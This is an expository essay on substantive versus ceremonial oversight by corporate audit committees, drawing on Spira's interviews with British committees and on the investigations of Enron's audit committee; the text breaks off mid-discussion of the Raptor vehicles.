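# Substantive and Ceremonial Oversight by Audit Committees

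## What audit committees do, and how substantive oversight differs from ceremonial

The audit committee of a company's board of directors oversees the company's financial reporting, internal controls (the procedures that keep its records accurate) and auditors. Its members are outside directors, who hold no job at the company. Executives prepare the accounts, and an independent accounting firm, the external auditor, checks them. The committee oversees both on behalf of shareholders, who are usually too numerous and scattered to do it themselves.

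The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, encouraged companies to form audit committees as early as 1940, and US stock exchanges first adopted requirements for them in the 1970s, largely at the SEC's urging, according to the SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003). Congress gave the committees new powers in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies.

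The law cannot determine how closely audit committee members scrutinize management. In substantive oversight, the committee gets its own information, questions it, and sometimes changes what management does. In ceremonial oversight, members hold meetings, receive papers, ask questions and approve minutes, but none of this changes management's decisions. Researchers have tried to distinguish the two since the 1990s and have mostly found both. *The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (2009), for example, found both in interviews with 42 US committee members.

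### Who sits on the committee and who informs it

*Audit Committee Effectiveness* (DeZoort, Hermanson and colleagues, 2002) reports that by 2002 the main US exchanges required at least three independent directors on the committee, all able to read financial statements and one with accounting or financial-management expertise. Sarbanes-Oxley added a stricter test of independence. Members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company, only directors' pay, and may not be affiliates of the company. The SEC extended the ban on fees to indirect payments, for instance through a spouse or a law firm in which the member is a partner. According to Grant Thornton's *The audit committee brief*, the UK's Corporate Governance Code similarly requires independent non-executive directors, recent and relevant financial experience, and competence in the company's sector, and it bars the chair of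 the board from membership. These tests mostly cover money and expertise and are much weaker at detecting friendship or deference.

Audit committee members rarely meet alone. The finance chief (chief financial officer in the US, finance director in the UK) normally attends, as does the audit partner, who leads the external auditor's work. The head of internal audit also normally attends. Internal auditors are the company's own staff who test its controls, and they usually report to both management and the committee. The chief executive and other senior managers may come too. The committee's chair often talks with the finance chief or the audit partner in a pre-meeting before the formal one. The members also hold private sessions, where they talk to the auditors or among themselves without management present. A New York Stock Exchange rule text filed with the SEC requires the committee to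 meet separately and periodically with management and with the internal auditors.

Most of what audit committee members know about the accounts comes first from written or spoken briefings by executives. The finance chief's staff draft the accounts and the papers that explain them. The external auditor is a second source of information about the same figures. Under *§ 78j–1* of the U.S. Code, the auditor must tell the committee about the company's critical accounting policies, any alternative treatments discussed with management, the effects of those alternatives, and which treatment the auditor prefers. It must also hand over other important written communications with management, such as its list of errors the company has not corrected. Tapestry Networks' *Audit Committee Realities* (2020) describes committees reviewing the auditor's plan for the year and its key judgments, such as whether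 an asset has lost value or how much a pending liability might cost. Internal audit is a third source, from inside the company.

Brennan and Kirwan (2015), in their research review *Audit Committees*, quote a committee member who told researchers that the internal and external auditors were the committee's "eyes and ears". The phrase is apt, but a little worrying, because auditors work largely from the company's own records and internal auditors have careers inside the company. DeZoort and colleagues point out that the committee meets only periodically, works from second-hand information and knows less about the business than the managers it oversees.

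### The powers in section 301

Section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley makes the committee directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the external auditor, and for resolving disagreements between the auditor and management over financial reporting. The auditor reports to the committee. The committee must set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting, including a way for employees to complain confidentially and anonymously. It can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must provide the funding the committee considers appropriate to pay them and the auditor. An exchange cannot list the shares of a company that fails to comply, though the company gets a chance to fix the problem first.

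A committee can satisfy the statute while barely using these considerable powers. Members who reappoint the same accounting firm every year on the finance chief's recommendation comply as fully as members who interview three firms and debate the choice.

### Two theories of the committee

In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) described an agency relationship, in which a principal hires an agent and delegates some decisions to them. Shareholders are principals in this sense, and managers are their agents. If both look after their own interests, managers will sometimes put theirs ahead of shareholders', so shareholders find it worth paying for monitoring. The total cost of the arrangement is what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct, and the loss that remains despite both. An audit committee is part of the monitoring cost, and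 it is worth having if it prevents losses larger than what it costs.

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a decision into four steps: initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. Where managers bear little of the financial consequence of their decisions, Fama and Jensen expected organisations to leave initiation and implementation to managers and give ratification and monitoring to others, with a board at the top. Applied to the accounts, this means the finance chief proposes a figure and books it, while the audit committee approves it and checks how it turned out. Ratifying means choosing which proposals go ahead, and a committee that approves everything may still be doing its job, provided it could have refused.

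Whether a committee could have refused depends on what it knows. Fama and Jensen thought insiders would naturally be the most influential directors because they hold detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on. They also expected an effective board to seek information about top managers from lower-level managers, and they cited a textbook that describes the audit committee as one channel for this information. Agency theory therefore does not imply that every committee will monitor well, and by its standard a committee that hears only from the finance chief monitors poorly.

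*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) asks why organisations kept acquiring formal offices, programmes and procedures when research kept finding that people largely ignored them in their daily work. It argues that organisations adopt these structures because the law, the professions and public opinion expect them. Having the expected structure brings legitimacy, and with it resources and some protection against charges of negligence, whether or not the work improves. When the structure does not suit the work, close inspection would expose the mismatch, so organisations resort to decoupling, which means letting what they do in practice differ from the structure they show the outside world. In one of the paper's examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates. People inside and outside the organisation assume that everyone is acting in good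 faith, and inspection becomes a ritual because real scrutiny would violate that assumption.

This line of thought, which came to be known as institutional theory, fits audit committees well. The law requires them, they look much alike from company to company, and their existence reassures investors before the members have done any work. They are also a form of inspection, which Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to turn into ceremony. The British researcher Laura Spira later took a similar view, describing members' questioning as a performance.

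One cannot infer what an audit committee does from the company's reason for having it. A board may set one up only because the stock exchange requires it, and then appoint three people who persistently challenge management. Meyer and Rowan denied that ceremonial confidence is fraudulent. In their account, the people who keep up appearances also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society better or worse. The theories differ on what happens to management's decisions, which an observer can examine.

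### Signs of each kind

Minutes are a poor guide to whether oversight is substantive, since a ceremonial committee can keep excellent ones. Agenda control is a better sign. This is the power to decide what a committee discusses, in what order, with which papers and for how long. It is reasonable for the finance chief to write the first draft of the agenda, because the finance chief knows what is coming. The chair's response matters more, particularly whether the chair adds items, moves them up or sends papers back.

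A better sign of substantive oversight is that the committee receives information management did not prepare. Sweeney and Vallario, writing in the *Journal of Accountancy* after the Enron scandal, quote Barbara Hackman Franklin, who then headed the audit committees of Aetna and Dow Chemical. One of her committees was considering a write-down of goodwill, the premium a company has paid for businesses it bought. Franklin said the members would once have approved it without hesitation, because the company had obtained an outside opinion that the value was fair. This time they asked to see the workpapers behind the numbers. Franklin does not say whether the write-down changed as a result, so her account is evidence that the committee probed, but it doesn't show whether the probing had any influence.

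A substantive committee also follows up on its questions. If it asks one in March, it puts the answer on the June agenda, names someone responsible for it, and notices if the answer has shifted. The most direct sign of substantive oversight is a decision that changes because of the committee, such as a revised figure, a longer disclosure, or the retention of an auditor whom the finance chief wanted to replace. This sign is also the hardest to interpret over a short period, because good managers give a committee little to change. A year without a correction is very weak evidence of ceremonial oversight, but ten years without one would be stronger evidence at a company with many contestable estimates.

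The survey *How U.S. audit committees oversee internal control over financial reporting* grades particular practices, not whole committees, as more substantive, extensive and proactive or as more ceremonial and limited. This seems right, because the same committee may question the auditor closely about revenue and approve the internal audit plan with little scrutiny.

### A disputed estimate, handled twice

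A hypothetical company makes pumps. In the fourth quarter it ships $200 million of them to distributors, who may return any they cannot sell. The company may count as revenue only the sales it expects to keep after returns. The finance chief estimates returns at 4%, which gives revenue of $192 million. The audit partner thinks 9% is more likely, which gives $182 million. The company has told investors to expect at least $190 million.

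In the ceremonial version, the finance chief drafts the agenda and puts "significant estimates" near the end, after a long presentation on new software. The one-page paper says that 4% matches the average of the past three years. Two weeks earlier, the audit partner argued unsuccessfully for 9%, but has since decided that 4% is barely within an acceptable range. The higher figure appears on page 31 of the auditor's written report, and nobody mentions it. When a member asks whether the auditors are comfortable, the partner says they are. The minutes accurately record that the committee reviewed the significant estimates and discussed them with the external auditor, and the company reports $192 million.

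In the substantive version, the chair calls the audit partner a week before the meeting and asks what the auditors and management have disagreed about. The chair then puts product returns first on the agenda and asks internal audit for the return rate in each of the past twelve quarters. The rate was about 3% in the first nine quarters and about 8% in the last three, after the company gave distributors more generous terms. The average is roughly 4%, so the finance chief's paper was accurate but misleading. In the private session, the members ask the partner which figure the partner would have booked. The finance chief revises the estimate to 8%, and the company reports $184 million and misses its forecast. At a later meeting, the committee compares the estimate with actual pump returns.

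Suppose instead that internal audit had found a steady 4% in all twelve quarters. The committee would have been right to leave the finance chief's figure unchanged. The company would have reported $192 million, as in the ceremonial version, and the two sets of minutes might have been identical.

### Why a quiet meeting is ambiguous

When no one argues in an audit committee meeting, the members may be passive, or the dispute may already have been settled. Brennan and Kirwan cite a 2006 study by Yves Gendron and Jean Bédard in which members said that they did not have to arbitrate difficult disputes. The members believed that the committee's power forced management and the auditor to settle beforehand in private. Malaysian research in the same review gives this some support. Auditors and managers there often negotiated over contentious accounting, and took very material issues to the committee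 when they could not resolve them.

An audit committee's mere presence can plausibly keep people honest, but members have an obvious interest in believing this, so their word for it should carry limited weight. A finance chief at the pump company who expects the chair to ask for quarterly data will propose 8% from the start, and the meeting will be quiet because the committee has already had its effect. The meeting will be just as quiet if an audit partner who expects no support from the members drops the 9% beforehand. To tell which had happened, an observer would need to know what each side wanted two weeks earlier and who gave way.

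## Agendas and papers in British audit committees, 1994 to 1996

Outsiders rarely learn what happens before an audit committee meets. For *The role of the audit committee within the UK framework of corporate governance and accountability*, her doctoral thesis, Laura Spira (1998) interviewed people who prepared for the meetings and sat in them to find out. She made the argument more briefly in an article, *Ceremonies of Governance* (1999), and returned to it in a 2002 book. Some of her interviewees spoke frankly about how a finance chief can steer a committee without breaking any rule.

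Audit committees had spread quickly through large British companies. The Financial Reporting Council, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up the Cadbury Committee in 1991, and its 1992 code recommended that listed companies have audit committees with at least three non-executive directors. The Cadbury Committee reasoned that these directors would protect auditors from pressure by executives, which would make the accounts more reliable. No law required companies to follow the recommendation, but by June 1995 nearly all of the 350 largest had an audit committee. There was little evidence that the committees worked. When Spira asked a finance chief she knew why the company had one, the finance chief said that people would otherwise ask questions and that the company wouldn't look very good after Cadbury.

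### Whom she interviewed

Between February 1994 and October 1996, Spira interviewed 21 people. Twelve came from five large companies, which she gave the pseudonyms Runic, Glengarry, Scrimshaw, Harrier and Hobson. These twelve were four finance chiefs, three heads of internal audit, two committee chairs, two deputy chairmen and one audit partner. The other nine, mostly auditors and non-executive directors, had no tie to a particular company. The interviewees also described their experience at 29 other companies.

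Her requests to attend audit committee meetings went to the company chairmen, who all refused. The chair of Runic's audit committee tried to explain why, saying that members had to make borderline judgments and sometimes realised later that they had been wrong. Runic gave her copies of its minutes, and Glengarry and Harrier let her read theirs under supervision. She saw no minutes from the other companies.

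Almost everything she learned about the meetings was therefore what participants chose to tell her. Where several people from one company talked to her, she could compare their accounts. People who had attended the same meetings disagreed even about whether everyone always sat in the same places.

### How a finance chief could steer the committee

The agenda was the first opportunity to shape a meeting. Formally, the company secretary prepared it after talking to the finance chief, the committee's chair and sometimes others. At Runic, the finance chief said he prepared it himself and called it "probably the most powerful single tool" for controlling a meeting. Spira points out that a crowded agenda can prevent full debate, which benefits anyone who wants to avoid it. This matters a good deal for a committee that meets for only a few hours a year.

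The finance chiefs of Glengarry and Scrimshaw stressed that they did not write the agenda alone. At Scrimshaw, the finance chief, the company secretary and the head of internal audit drafted it together. Glengarry had a similar arrangement, except that the committee's chair approved the agenda and could add or delete items. A shared draft is harder for one person to slant, but everyone who drafted Scrimshaw's was an employee of the company the committee was supposed to oversee.

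The next step was a pre-meeting with the chair. Runic's finance chief valued it because "people tend to agree with you when you talk to them", which made it possible to lead the chair towards a conclusion or stress one point of view. Harrier's chair lived in New York and flew in for board meetings. The finance chief usually met her in a car at Heathrow airport and briefed her on the way into London. He also had considerable influence over the agenda, minutes and papers, so she may well have heard only his version of each agenda item before the meeting.

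Harrier's chair depended on the finance chief for her briefing, but she did not always defer to him. Attendance at the committee had grown to about 16 people at its last meeting, only three of them non-executive directors. When the finance chief suggested telling a couple of the others to stay away, the chair refused. He told Spira that she suspected him of trying to keep someone out. Spira suspected that the crowd might actually suit him, since a large audience can intimidate anyone with an awkward point to raise.

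A pre-meeting is not in itself a sign of ceremonial oversight, and it is better than the chair arriving unprepared. Glengarry's finance chief always took the chair through the papers beforehand, and the chair used the time to ask detailed technical questions.

Management was also involved in preparing the auditors' papers. Runic's auditors wrote a memorandum for the committee on the figures in the accounts and how to present them. Before it reached the members, it went through the company's chairman and chief executive, with some involvement from the finance chief. Glengarry's auditors would not submit a paper until management had agreed the facts in it. The finance chief said there would otherwise be "dreadful trouble" over things the directors thought irrelevant.

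Management has a legitimate reason to approve the papers before the meeting. An auditor who has misread a contract should find out beforehand, and the committee has too little time to spend it correcting slips. But in accounting it is often hard to separate facts from judgments. At the hypothetical pump company, management could "correct" the audit partner's estimate of returns by pointing to the three-year average, and a sentence about the last three quarters might be cut in the process. The Cadbury Committee had wanted a direct link between auditors and non-executive directors. In Spira's view, management's prior approval of the papers bypassed that link.

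Runic's audit partner said that his firm also helped the finance chief, sometimes suggesting what he should tell the committee and drafting it for him. This may have been innocent, but a member who heard the same opinion from both the finance chief and the auditor could easily have counted it as two independent opinions.

Audit committee members could receive a great deal of information and still not be informed. Scrimshaw's finance chief tried to cut the papers down, but the non-executives kept asking for more. Runic's finance chief, who chaired an audit committee at another company, thought that members other than the chair probably just leafed through the papers. At Scrimshaw, the papers and discussions were full of company acronyms. When a new member asked at his first meeting what they meant, the other members were visibly relieved, according to the head of internal audit, because they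 had never dared to ask.

The last opportunity came after the meeting, when Runic's company secretary wrote the minutes and cleared them with the committee's chair. The finance chief cleared them too. He said that he wanted them to be factual, and that such minutes were hard work for someone without a financial background. The full board learned what the committee had done mainly from the minutes, and interviewees said that boards usually accepted the committee's recommendations with little comment. Whoever settled the wording therefore influenced what most directors learned about the matter.

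Runic also shows the limits of minutes as evidence. Its head of internal audit complained to Spira that the committee put his items low on the agenda and hardly discussed them, but in the minutes she read, internal audit dominated the discussions. Spira thought the mismatch reflected his poor relations with the others, and he had annoyed the committee's chair by attacking the external auditor's fees. She may be right, but the finance chief, to whom he reported, had cleared the minutes, so they cannot establish whether his account of the meetings was accurate.

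The interviews show that finance chiefs could control agendas and that at least one thought of agendas in those terms, but they cannot show how often anyone abused that control. Nobody told Spira of a particular item that a finance chief had kept off an agenda, or of a minute that one had rewritten to hide something, though people who had done such things would have been unlikely to volunteer them. Glengarry's finance chief insisted that when he and the auditors preferred different treatments of an item, his paper to the committee had set out both.

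### What stood in the way

Runic's finance chief also said that the main limit on his influence was the auditors' memorandum, which he described as a parallel source of information. If the auditors had listed a matter as important, he could not leave it out or belittle it, though he added that this worked only if the auditors were strong enough. Management saw the memorandum first, which weakens the protection but does not remove it. A finance chief can drop a topic from his own list without telling anyone, but he needs the auditors' agreement to drop it from their paper.

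He thought much also depended on the strength of the committee's chair, because the other members tended to turn up on the day and rely on their general knowledge. For years Runic's chairman had chaired the audit committee while he was also an executive. His successor as committee chair admitted that under that arrangement some things could be "steam-rollered through".

The new chair held no executive post, but he knew the people he oversaw. He also chaired the audit committee of another company with the same audit team, and he met the auditors socially. The audit partner and the finance chief had known each other since both were more junior. The connections were even closer at Glengarry, where the finance chief had been the audit partner on the company's accounts and the committee chair had been the company's finance chief.

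Spira distinguishes independence of connection, which means having no close ties to the company, from independence of mind, which means being willing to form one's own view. Interviewees with close ties said that they had independence of mind and that it mattered more. This belief was convenient for them, but Glengarry gives it some support. The audit committee's chair there was the company's former finance chief and knew where to look. The head of internal audit said that he worried at issues like a dog with a bone, and that meetings were tense because this frustrated the company's chairman. A separate problem, according to the head of internal audit, was that he had not quite stopped doing his old job.

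Members could ask questions whatever the papers contained. Glengarry's finance chief, who agreed the facts beforehand, described this freedom as the safeguard against his doing so. It is a safeguard only if members know enough to notice what is missing, and heads of internal audit doubted that they did. Runic's head of internal audit would have liked far more questions. He also wanted the committee to ask him to check whether projects had delivered the results management promised the board, but it never did.

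Private sessions with the auditors were another safeguard. One experienced committee chair thought them so important that he usually saw the auditors before the main meeting, and he believed that the mere existence of these sessions deterred fraud and incompetence. Runic had made them routine only in the past year, and at Harrier the executives tended to stay in the room. Scrimshaw's finance chief called it "a session we allow", as if the members needed his permission. Runic's audit partner said he would be surprised to have anything to raise in private that he could not say in front of the executives. This could mean either that relations were good or that the auditor had already given way.

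### The guarantees at Runic

Spira followed these influences through one disputed decision at Runic, which sold expensive specialised equipment and gave guarantees to help customers finance their purchases. If a customer failed, Runic might have to pay, but it could recover some of the money from the equipment. For years its accounts had disclosed only the net exposure, the amount guaranteed less the estimated value of the equipment. The alternative was to disclose the gross exposure, the full amount guaranteed.

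People cared about the equipment's value because a fall could greatly increase Runic's net exposure. To take invented figures, suppose that Runic had guaranteed £500 million against equipment worth £450 million. Its gross exposure would be £500 million and its net exposure £50 million. If the equipment lost 20% of its value, it would be worth £360 million, and the net exposure would rise to £140 million. Outside specialists provided the real valuations, and the finance chief described their work as "a bit of black magic".

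In the early 1990s the second-hand value of the equipment was falling and customers were getting into difficulty. At least two members of the audit committee wanted the gross figure. One was an American worried about lawsuits, and another was a banker who wanted to know the full exposure. The finance chief objected that the gross figure would frighten people and was meaningless, because the equipment would never be worth nothing. British accounting rules did not settle the matter.

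The auditors at first favoured the gross figure. Before the decisive committee meeting in March 1995, the executives persuaded them to accept a compromise, in which Runic would publish the net figure and state how it would change if equipment values fell by 20%. At the meeting, the audit partner confirmed that the compromise complied with accounting standards. One member still objected because he thought the 20% example would produce a speculative number that readers could misinterpret. He thought the gross figure with a proper explanation might be better.

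The members would not approve the compromise. They asked the finance chief to write a paper for the full board setting out the arguments on each side. The board met about a week later. Before it did, the executives wavered, and at one point they intended to publish the gross figure. Then they returned to the compromise with what the finance chief called new or forgotten arguments. The board adopted the compromise, though not every director agreed.

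This episode shows several of the finance chief's advantages. By the time the members met, the audit partner, their most useful ally, had changed sides. The finance chief wrote the paper that put the members' case to the board, and the week's delay gave him time to improve his own. Spira describes the episode using actor-network theory, a school of sociology that studies how people recruit and keep allies. On her reading, the executives won because they recruited the auditors, but she could not establish how they did it. The audit partner never explained his change of mind, and his friendship with the finance chief may have had nothing to do with it.

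Yet this is also rather good evidence of substantive oversight. The members understood a technical question, held out against both management and the auditors, and forced a debate at the full board. Runic's readers got more information than in earlier years. The committee was not solely responsible for this, because the company was planning to raise money from investors and the executives accepted that this called for fuller disclosure. But the executives would hardly have considered publishing the gross figure without pressure to do so.

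### Questions, consensus and comfort

Spira argues more broadly that the meeting is a performance in which members take part mainly by asking questions. Some questions are already answered in the papers. Others are predictable, and the finance chief can answer them on the spot. A few are unexpected and may require further work. In each case the member shows independence by asking, the finance chief or auditor shows competence by answering, and they continue until the member is satisfied. The committee can then tell the board that it has reached a consensus. Because independent people appear to have tested the matter, their agreement is worth more than a statement by management.

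This consensus produces "comfort", a word her interviewees used constantly. Comfort is the feeling that somebody has the risks under control and that there will be no nasty surprises. She took the idea from Brian Pentland, who had watched teams of auditors at work and argued in 1993 that they made themselves comfortable with a client's figures and then passed that comfort on to the public through the audit report. In her version, the finance chief and the auditors reassure the committee, the committee reassures the board, and the board reassures investors and lenders through the annual report. Each group knows less about the accounts than the one before it. Investors usually learn only that the committee exists, who is on it and that it has met.

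Runic's finance chief gave an example of how the process starts. A member might say he had thought foreign exchange hedging was a big risk, and ask why it ranked so low in the internal audit plan. The head of internal audit would explain the grading, and the finance chief would add that it was all under control. Spira considers such exchanges a necessary formality, because the members seemed satisfied with soothing replies. Her interpretation is plausible, but she relied on the finance chief's summary, which left out the details of an explanation that could have been good.

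Finance chiefs did not always want an easy meeting. Scrimshaw's finance chief said he did not want a 20-minute meeting held only to satisfy the Cadbury code. He talked proudly of a previous company whose committee, full of famous businessmen, had been much tougher. Spira explains this too as performance, since surviving hard questions from eminent people is good for everyone's reputation.

If the theory treats gentle questions as ceremony and hard questions as better ceremony, it is difficult to think of any question that would count against it. One way to test it is to look at what changed after the questions were answered. Spira did not collect such outcomes systematically, and the few she reports point in different directions. Runic's committee resolved to follow up a foreign subsidiary's refusal to admit the company's internal auditors, while Glengarry's head of internal audit said that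 he had sometimes brought the members both the problem and its solution.

Her account of consensus is more persuasive. She had planned to ask about disputes, but interviewees kept telling her this was the wrong thing to ask about. One veteran director said that people join a board because they sympathise with those running the business, and "you're not looking for trouble". Hobson's deputy chairman said that any contentious issue would be dealt with before the committee met. If most directors feel this way, what management can do before the meeting matters more than anything said in it.

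Spira has the least evidence for her claim that comfort reaches people outside the company. She interviewed no lenders, and only one person who worked for an institutional investor. She relies instead on two studies by others. Tsui and colleagues found in 1994 that bankers saw less risk in a loan when they knew that the borrower had an audit committee. In a 1996 survey by Felton and colleagues, which concerned governance in general, investors said that they would pay up to 16% more for shares in companies they considered well governed. Both findings are consistent with her theory, but we would also expect them if audit committees really did reduce risk and bankers and investors had noticed.

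### How far to trust the interviews

Spira called her sample "opportunistic". She found participants through personal contacts and introductions, and by approaching people who had spoken or written publicly about the subject. She later wrote to six companies that a consultancy had ranked as leaders in governance reporting, but none took part. The people who agreed were probably more confident about their committees than most. That makes their praise for the committees less useful as evidence but their admissions more credible. Runic's finance chief, for example, had nothing to gain by explaining how to manipulate a meeting.

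Twenty-one people are too few to show how common any of this was, and the findings may not apply to other settings. British committees were voluntary, and several were still learning how to operate. Harrier's was still establishing its procedures, and Scrimshaw had just appointed new members and auditors. Runic's was about ten years old, so inexperience cannot explain everything she heard there. The committees also lacked the powers that Sarbanes-Oxley later gave American ones. An auditor whom the committee hires and pays has more reason to resist when management wants to edit a paper, although the law does not stop management from asking to see it first.

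Brennan and Kirwan think that Spira contradicts herself to some extent in the 1999 article, because she treats the committees as symbols and then observes that even passive ones strengthen governance in practice. It is not obvious how a passive committee could do this. The thesis describes one as a committee that a company probably set up in response to Cadbury, and that copies the code's model terms of reference, meets briefly just before the board, and accepts what management gives it.

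The interviews suggest that the answer is deterrence. Runic's finance chief compared appearing before the audit committee to being called before a select committee of the House of Commons, where even powerful people must appear and cannot bluff. On this view, the ceremony has substance because managers take it seriously. The contradiction is then mostly verbal, because "ceremonial" can mean either that a committee has no effect on management or that it works through appearances, and Spira seems to use it in both senses. Yves Gendron and his colleagues later concluded from their own interviews that audit committee meetings were "not mere rituals".

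Audit committees may have deterred some errors and frauds, but nobody counted the ones that managers decided against. Her interviewees expected little deterrent effect on a determined wrongdoer. At Scrimshaw, Glengarry and Runic, they brought up Robert Maxwell, the publisher who had plundered his companies' pension funds, and most of them doubted that an audit committee would have stopped him.

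## Enron's audit committee, 1999 to 2001

Enron, a Houston energy company, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Less than seven weeks earlier, it had announced heavy losses on deals with a partnership that its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, had created and managed. Enron's audit committee had twice reviewed the company's dealings with Fastow's partnerships and let them continue.

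The evidence on Enron is much better than Spira's on the British committees, because two investigations obtained the committee's minutes and papers. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) examined the partnerships for Enron's board in *Report of Investigation*, usually called the Powers Report. The report has gaps because they could not compel anyone to testify, and neither Fastow nor the external auditor, Arthur Andersen, gave them much help. Herbert Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee during the events and took no part in judging the directors, so those judgments belong to William Powers and Raymond Troubh alone. They appear in a chapter on oversight that two law professors, Baird and Picker (2002), reprinted for their students in *Enron*.

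The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) came out five months later. The subcommittee's staff had subpoena powers, collected more than a million pages of documents and interviewed 13 current and former directors, who all had the same lawyers. David Duncan, the Andersen partner in charge of the audit, did not speak to investigators in either inquiry.

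### Members and meetings

The committee's members had unusually strong credentials. Robert Jaedicke, its chair for more than ten years, was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school. John Wakeham was a British chartered accountant and former cabinet minister who chaired another company's audit committee. Wendy Gramm had headed the US commodity futures regulator. The Senate subcommittee thought that John Mendelsohn, who ran a cancer hospital, was the only one of the six members in 2001 who had limited familiarity with complex accounting.

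None of the committee's six members worked for Enron, but some had financial ties to it. Enron paid Wakeham $72,000 for consulting in 2000, on top of his director's pay, and Enron and its chairman, Kenneth Lay, gave Mendelsohn's hospital nearly $600,000 over five years. Sarbanes-Oxley later banned fees like Wakeham's, though probably not gifts like those to the hospital. It is hard to tell how much the money affected the members' oversight. Wakeham was the only director who told investigators he had worried that Andersen was too close to management.

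The committee normally met five times a year, for one to two hours, on the afternoon before a board meeting. This totaled five to ten hours a year for a company with $100 billion in revenue. Committee chairs typically settled the agenda with management by telephone. Lay and Enron's president, Jeffrey Skilling, usually attended. Jaedicke rarely spoke to Andersen between meetings, and no other member had ever called the firm.

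In a single meeting on 12 February 2001, the committee heard Andersen's conclusions on the year's accounts and internal controls, reviewed a year of deals with Fastow's partnerships, and met privately with the auditors. The committee's new charter bears the same date. Andersen also gave its annual assurance of its independence in February.

### What Andersen told the committee about risk

In February 1999, the committee met in London for about 90 minutes, at the start of a company trip for directors. David Duncan presented the 1998 accounts, the audit and the internal controls. He and a colleague, Thomas Bauer, also presented a one-page table of four areas of Enron's accounting, including "highly structured transactions". The table rated the risk in each area as high, medium or low for accounting judgments, disclosure judgments and rule changes. Every area had at least one "high" rating.

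Duncan spoke from a fuller version, which the members did not receive. It listed nine accounting practices. At the bottom he had written that Andersen was "on board" with all of them, but that many "push limits" and that others could take a different view. Bauer later confirmed through his lawyer that the auditors had told the committee this and had described some areas as "at the edge".

Jaedicke remembered the meeting differently. At a U.S. Senate hearing in May 2002, he testified that he did not recall the words "push limits" and had taken "high" to mark the areas that were important to Enron and needed careful judgment. His reading had some basis, since a "high" under rule changes meant only that the rules might well change. But Senator Carl Levin pointed out that, by the same logic, a "high" under accounting judgments meant that the judgment itself was risky.

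Bauer's account is not decisive either, because Andersen was facing a criminal trial when he gave it and the firm had an interest in showing that it had warned its client. Duncan's handwritten note is better evidence, but it shows at most what he intended to say. The exact words matter less than either side suggested, because Jaedicke also testified that the members knew Enron was engaged in "high-risk and innovative transactions".

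According to the Senate subcommittee, no member objected, asked for a second opinion or called for more cautious accounting. Andersen did not recommend any change. It gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001, with much the same result. Jaedicke said he offered the auditors a private session at every meeting. When members used these sessions to ask how Andersen felt about the complex transactions, the usual answer was "one of comfort", and Spira's interviewees had also used the word "comfort".

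Andersen's partners were much less comfortable in private. Their internal assessments in 1999 and 2000 put Enron in the firm's "maximum" risk category and referred to "form over substance transactions", deals whose legal form did not match their economic reality. Jaedicke said he had never heard the phrase, and that the discussion would have been very different if Duncan had given the committee such a document.

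On 5 February 2001, 14 Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They talked about Fastow's conflict of interest and reportedly decided to suggest that a special committee of directors check whether his deals were fair. Duncan and Bauer, who reportedly attended, met Enron's audit committee a week later. According to the chapter in Baird and Picker, Duncan told the members that Andersen had found no material weaknesses in Enron's controls. None of the members the investigators interviewed remembered the auditors raising any concern, even in the private session.

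Andersen had an obvious reason to keep quiet, since Enron paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting. Andersen also did some of Enron's internal auditing and helped design the transactions it later audited. Jaedicke considered this an advantage because he thought early involvement helped Andersen get the accounting right, and an outside firm would judge the controls more freely than Enron's employees. He also pointed out that Enron still had its own internal auditors and a large risk department. But the arrangement made the committee's sources less independent of one another, because Andersen was unlikely to raise a doubt as internal auditor that it had kept to itself as external auditor.

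### The finance chief's partnerships

Enron wanted to sell slow-earning assets, such as stakes in power plants, to raise cash and keep debt off its balance sheet, but buyers were hard to find. Fastow, Enron's finance chief, offered to raise money from outside investors and run two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that would buy assets quickly. This put him on both sides of the deals. If Enron was willing to accept $60 million for a power plant, Fastow would know, and his partnership would have no reason to offer $70 million.

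Enron's code of conduct prohibited employees from profiting from a company that did business with Enron, unless the chief executive decided that the arrangement would do no harm. Lay, who was also chief executive, made this exception for Fastow and asked the board to ratify it. In June 1999, the directors approved LJM1 in a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a stock split, a corporate jet and a Middle Eastern power plant. They approved LJM2 that October.

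Andersen's staff had disliked the idea from the start. Benjamin Neuhausen, an accounting specialist there, asked in an email why any director "in his or her right mind" would approve it. Duncan agreed that it was a bad idea and replied that Andersen would require the board's approval. Andersen was treating that approval as a safeguard, while the directors were relying on Andersen's. Norman Blake, a member of the finance committee, testified to the U.S. Senate that he had asked whether Andersen had reviewed LJM2, and that the chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, said Andersen was "fine with it". Blake said the board would never have approved LJM2 if Andersen had expressed reservations.

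The board also required Causey and the chief risk officer, Richard Buy, to approve every deal between Enron and LJM2, and the audit committee to review the deals once a year. In these reviews, the committee was checking Causey's work using information he had prepared.

At the first review, in February 2000, the members received a single page listing eight deals, with each deal's name, approximate value and a description of ten words or fewer. A year later they received two pages listing twelve deals. The Senate subcommittee found that each review took 15 to 30 minutes, while Powers and Troubh put it at 10 to 15. Even at 30 minutes, the 2001 review averaged two and a half minutes per deal. The members never asked for the approval sheets, which were usually only a few pages long. Causey assured them that the deals were at arm's length, on terms that unrelated parties would have agreed to.

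Both lists were incomplete. The first left out two deals, and the second left out assets that Enron had sold to the partnerships and then bought back. A buyback suggests that the original sale may not have been real. Causey said he did not know that anything was missing.

The largest entry on the 2001 list was $127 million for "Raptors I, II, III, IV". The Raptors were companies that Enron had set up with LJM2 to hedge its investments. In a genuine hedge, an outsider agrees to pay if an investment loses value, but the Raptors relied mainly on Enron's own shares to pay. Suppose an investment fell by $40 million and a Raptor held $50 million of Enron shares. Enron could report that the Raptor covered the loss, although no outsider had borne it. If Enron's shares then halved in value, the Raptor would have only $25 million, too little to cover the loss.

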